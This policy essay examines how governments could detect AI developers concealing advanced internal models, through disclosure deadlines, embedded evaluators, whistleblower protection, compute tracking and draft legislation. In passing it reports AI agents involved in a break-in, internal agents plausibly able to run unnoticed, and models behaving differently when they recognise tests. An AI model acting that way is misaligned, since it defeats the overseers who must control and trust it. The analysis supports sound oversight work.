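Disclosure rules for AI developers could follow those for listed companies, which file accounts every quarter and announce major events within four business days. A developer would report each quarter on how far AI had taken over its research, and file an extra report within four business days of discovering a big change. The reports would be based mainly on figures an inspector can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work and the share of that work's output that a person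 examines. The company's own estimates, such as how many researchers its agents are equivalent to, would only supplement these figures.

In the worked example of a developer and a regulator, many developers with evidence could stay silent because the regulator couldn't tell whether they had any. A law that makes every developer keep the same records removes that excuse, so the regulator can take a missing report as a sign that the evidence is unfavorable.

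The four-day deadline could also matter because Mythos Preview's six weeks inside Anthropic could have fallen between two quarterly reports. Under the deadline, if Anthropic had recognised on the first day that the model was greatly speeding up its research, it would have had to report this by 2 March 2026, 36 days before the announcement. Anthropic did brief US agencies before the launch, but no rule required it to.

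The weak point is that the developer decides when a change is big enough to report, and officials would need internal company information to challenge that decision. The blueprint would therefore let the government examine the underlying records. It is still a proposal, and for now developers' main reporting duties in the United States come from state laws, which are looser.

Kokotajlo also wants the public to get much of this information. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, he suggests that once a developer's models reach an agreed test score, the company should post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. It should also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally, and publish its case that the work is safe. Employees should be able to criticise that case in public without asking permission. He and the policy analyst Dean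 Ball had published a shorter list in Time in October 2024, asking companies to tell the public when a model first shows a major new capability, say what goals they are training it to have, publish their safety arguments and protect whistleblowers.

Kokotajlo also wants chief executives to promise that they won't train AGI in secret. A company that promised this could no longer describe its silence as ordinary confidentiality, and its staff could hold it to the promise. But a developer could put off the test that triggers the leaderboard, and voluntary promises have a mixed record. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google promised the Biden White House it would publish reports on significant new models, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. No frontier developer has opened its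 internal models to anything like 10,000 outsiders.

### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have gone further toward letting a few outsiders work inside the company. Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Until recently, outside testers usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so they couldn't have caught it. The danger also depends on how well a company watches its models, which nobody can learn by testing the models alone. Finally, some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

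METR had already shown that part of this was possible. For a report published in the first half of 2026, it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge, though only on a small scale (*Progress Report*, 2026).

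The table shows the main arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced since September.

| Evaluator | Developer | Size or length | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Assess risks and publish the results |
| Accenture | Anthropic | | Examine models and safety practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Check whether models covertly work against their developer |
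| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | | Study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems the stronger of the two. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that METR's team can use nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's analysis.

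OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November, and critics quickly pointed out that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, the field has no standards yet, and the company expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme is good news but not what Altman pledged.

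OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo publishes. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights an essential part of the deal.

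A published note that OpenAI declined to confirm a fact may be more useful than it looks, because it shows readers that there was something to confirm and lets them draw their own conclusions.

The programmes are small, though. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Apollo's pilot amounts to 24 months of one person's work. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face break-in covered billions of runs, so evaluators will have to rely heavily on the company's search tools and on staff who tell them where to look. Both programmes are also voluntary, and they inform governments mainly through published reports, so officials might not learn of an alarming early finding for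 months.

### Who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator who depends on a developer for income may not want to upset it. Financial auditors have had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and in 2002 Congress set up a board to inspect auditors.

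Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But it pays Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties. Goodfire looks more like a contractor to OpenAI than an auditor, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

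Nonprofit evaluators can also depend on the developers they study. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR also analysed the agents' records with a model from the same family that took part in the attack. Its report was unflattering to OpenAI, so the credits don't seem to have won the company much favour. Developers may have more influence through access than through money, because an evaluator that offends one can lose its access and has few other frontier developers to study.

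Americans for Responsible Innovation would have developers pay into a fund that the regulator manages. It would also cap the share of income an evaluator could earn from any one developer, rotate evaluators, and restrict moves between evaluators and the companies they examine. In the final phase of its plan, the developer would choose one evaluator for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. Any marked difference between their findings would lead to a review, so a lenient evaluator would have reason to worry about being contradicted. This arrangement works only if there are enough competent evaluators, so the group wants government examiners to do the work first and keep doing a share of it permanently.

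Evaluators also need to stop developers from preparing for their tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested a Google model without Google seeing the questions. Hiding the questions doesn't prove that the model is the best one the company has, which only somebody with wider access could check.

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits starting in 2028. California's legislature has also passed a bill that would have the state certify independent evaluators by January 2028.

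### Protecting employees who speak up

A developer can withhold documents from an evaluator more easily than it can hide facts from its own researchers. Whistleblower protection makes concealment riskier because those researchers have less to lose by talking.

OpenAI's old exit terms show how a company can make it more expensive for employees to speak out. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company released former staff from the promise. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI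 and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about risks.

In the earlier example, 50 people who each had a 1% chance of exposing a secret project made a leak about 40% likely. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 3%, the total becomes:

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%

A developer could undo this by telling fewer people. If only 15 people know, the figure falls to about 37%. Protecting whistleblowers could therefore encourage internal secrecy that makes safety mistakes harder to notice. But 15 people can't do much research unless AI does most of the work.

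Legal protection also has to cover more than reports of crimes, because hiding a model's abilities may break no law. And employees need to know in advance that the law covers them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputes his account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if staff believe him, they will tell evaluators less.

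California already protects some employees who report dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Our Priorities* calls for a right to warn for everyone developing frontier AI. Several draft federal bills include some protection, but Congress hasn't passed any of them.

### What chips, electricity and spending reveal

Officials could also watch for signs that are hard for a developer to hide. A large data centre needs building permits, a grid connection and cooling equipment that shows up in satellite photographs. Listed companies, including Anthropic since November, have to publish what they spend.

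Electricity gives a rough idea of how much training is possible. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The site then runs about 71,000 chips. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching 10^26 operations, the level at which the blueprint's rules begin to apply, takes:

10^26 ÷ (71,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 41 days

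An official who saw this site running for a year would know that its owner could have trained up to nine such models. The official wouldn't know whether it had trained any, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments. The official also wouldn't know how good the models were. If better methods cut the computing needed by two thirds, the same result would take two weeks, and the site's electricity bill would look the same. The blueprint acknowledges this weakness and recommends that the regulator revise its threshold regularly.

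A developer can rent computing power from several cloud companies so that no single site shows how much it uses. Spending often reflects what a company hopes to build, so it is closer to a timeline claim than to evidence of a finished system.

Indirect signs are most useful for checking other reports. If a developer states that a tenth of its computing power goes to autonomous AI research, an inspector can use an independent estimate of the total to work out how big that tenth is and whether the declared uses add up to everything the company runs. The US government doesn't routinely collect such figures. Jessica Maksimov argues for more openness about data centres in a July 2026 report listed on Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Research* page.

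### Making the truth less expensive

All these measures make hiding harder. A government can also lower the cost of proof, most simply by keeping what developers tell it confidential. In the worked example, cutting that cost from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the share of developers who stay silent from 60% to 20%. Much of the cost is the risk that rivals will learn from the proof, so a developer is likely to disclose more to an official who can keep it confidential. The August blueprint would exempt reports on AI research from freedom of information requests. The public would get only summaries on safety and oversight, plus regular reports that combine figures from all developers.

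Keeping these reports confidential has a downside for the public, because outside scientists can't spot mistakes in them and nobody can tell whether officials acted sensibly on what they read.

Governments can also be lenient with those who report their own failures. The United States has done this for pilots since 1976. A pilot who accidentally breaks a flying rule and reports it to NASA within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, unless there was a crime or an accident. NASA runs the scheme because pilots wouldn't confess so freely to the Federal Aviation Administration, which punishes them.

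AI developers have nothing comparable. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that in October Clayton's task force put Emil Michael in charge of designing how developers should warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. Michael is the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" talks with the companies, but also wants the public to see the government as a cop on the beat. Developers may find it hard to confide in a government that polices them. Clayton is considering compulsory incident reports, and his recommendations are due in February 2027.

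Lawsuits give developers another reason not to disclose incidents. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI had itself admitted to that break-in. No state can be expected to ignore an attack on another company because the company responsible admitted it, but other developers will have noticed that the admission did not protect OpenAI.

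Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers should not face penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, and that they should be able to correct honest errors safely. Companies would still face penalties for knowingly false reports. The proposal doesn't address developers' greatest fear, losing the use of a model, because a truthful report could still give officials grounds to halt it.

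### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that addresses this fear. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had been showing it to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the main terms. Officials could stop the release or use of a model only if they could foresee an imminent disaster, meaning over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., could order one.

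| | Export order of June 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Commerce Department | Commerce Department only | Senior officials named in the law |
| When a judge rules | Only if the developer sues | Before the halt | Afterwards; the halt ends after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it |
| What officials must show | No published standard | Imminent risk above the thresholds | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |

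On the favourable reading, Anthropic's draft makes disclosure less risky for developers. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a $23 million suspension gave disclosure an expected cost of $2.3 million, so a $1 million fine was too small to deter silence. If having to convince a judge cuts that chance to 2%, the expected cost falls to $460,000, and the fine is enough if officials would discover the silence at least 46% of the time. The draft would also make discovery more likely by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

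The draft can also be read as shielding developers from the government. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the approach lax and objects that developers could pay the evaluators, though Anthropic's draft forbids tying payment to the result. The thresholds are high, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. Officials would have to show that a disaster was imminent, using evidence that the developer mostly holds. An AI agent could do a lot of harm while lawyers prepared the case. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic argued in June that states should keep their powers until a strong federal law existed.

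Both readings have some merit. The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June, so the company isn't choosing a friendlier regulator. Its protection would come from the judge, the thresholds and the ban on action by other agencies. Amazon's jailbreak would almost certainly not have met the thresholds, and from what outsiders know, it shouldn't have. But the same rules would make it hard to stop a dangerous model before the danger was obvious. The blueprint's approach, a short halt followed soon by a judge's review, seems a better compromise. A mistaken halt would last three days if officials let it lapse. If they asked for an extension, it would stay in force until the court ruled or a fixed period ran out.

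The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced in the summer, would require more of developers. It would sort them into three tiers, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. All of them would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Larger ones would also undergo annual independent audits and publish quarterly assessments of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The largest would face a further auditing regime. For concealment, the important difference from Anthropic's draft is the quarterly assessments. The draft calls for public reports on new models and regular outside evaluation, but without a fixed date for reporting, the public could more easily overlook a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never planned to release.

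Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and better than what other developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither. Senators have discussed a third approach, in which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law because Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough.

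### Does disclosure help rivals and adversaries?

Each of these remedies gives more people access to information, some of which could reach a competitor or a foreign government. Kokotajlo admits that his public proposals would let some bad actors learn things sooner. He thinks people exaggerate this harm, particularly company leaders and officials who would rather not publish. He says that a safety argument doesn't help anyone train a model faster, and that China will probably know about the capabilities anyway.

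Kokotajlo is more convincing about disclosing safety arguments than about disclosing capabilities. A company that gave 10,000 researchers access to its internal models would have to assume that the models' abilities would become public. Even if each researcher had only a one in 10,000 chance of leaking, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Such a leak is fine if the purpose is to inform the public, and Kokotajlo's researchers would never get the weights. But giving so many people access would be reckless if the model could find unpatched flaws in banking software. Officials, and those who can fix the flaws, should hear about such a model first.

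The objection has less force against confidential reports, but it still applies because governments leak and foreign spies target them. A regulator can reduce the risk by asking only for what it needs. For example, it can judge how much research AI is doing from shares of computing power and review rates, without learning how the developer trains its models. In January 2025, METR similarly argued that companies could publish how they decide to disclose dangerous capabilities without publishing everything about the models (METR).

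### What officials need in order to check

Information is of little use to a government that can't test it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines this problem in California. Under SB 53, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because developers have most of the expertise. Public bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

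Much depends on how the state settles details that lawmakers left open, including which companies the rules cover and how detailed their safety plans should be. Inspectors can compare a plan with what the company did if it names the tests and the results that would stop a release, but not if it mentions only "appropriate testing". Officials also need enough information about each serious incident to understand it, and a way to sort urgent reports from trivial ones. Singer and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its supply of evaluators, ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI takes over AI research completely.

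Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes an earlier report for California, which drew a lesson from tobacco companies that had misled the public for years despite the evidence. The report concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient". Checking a company's disclosures requires both testers, who can discover that a model has crossed a danger level and the company did nothing, and inspectors, who can discover that the company never ran the test.

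Both need skilled people, and developers want to hire them too. Two of the Carnegie report's contributors have since gone to frontier developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI. Another, Michael Chen, joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Congress could help by paying for more staff. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year and have it license independent evaluators, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That would be a large sum for a testing office, though Anthropic was earning more than that every day in June 2026. The bill would also suspend state laws on model development for three years, which Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes as perhaps its most controversial provision.
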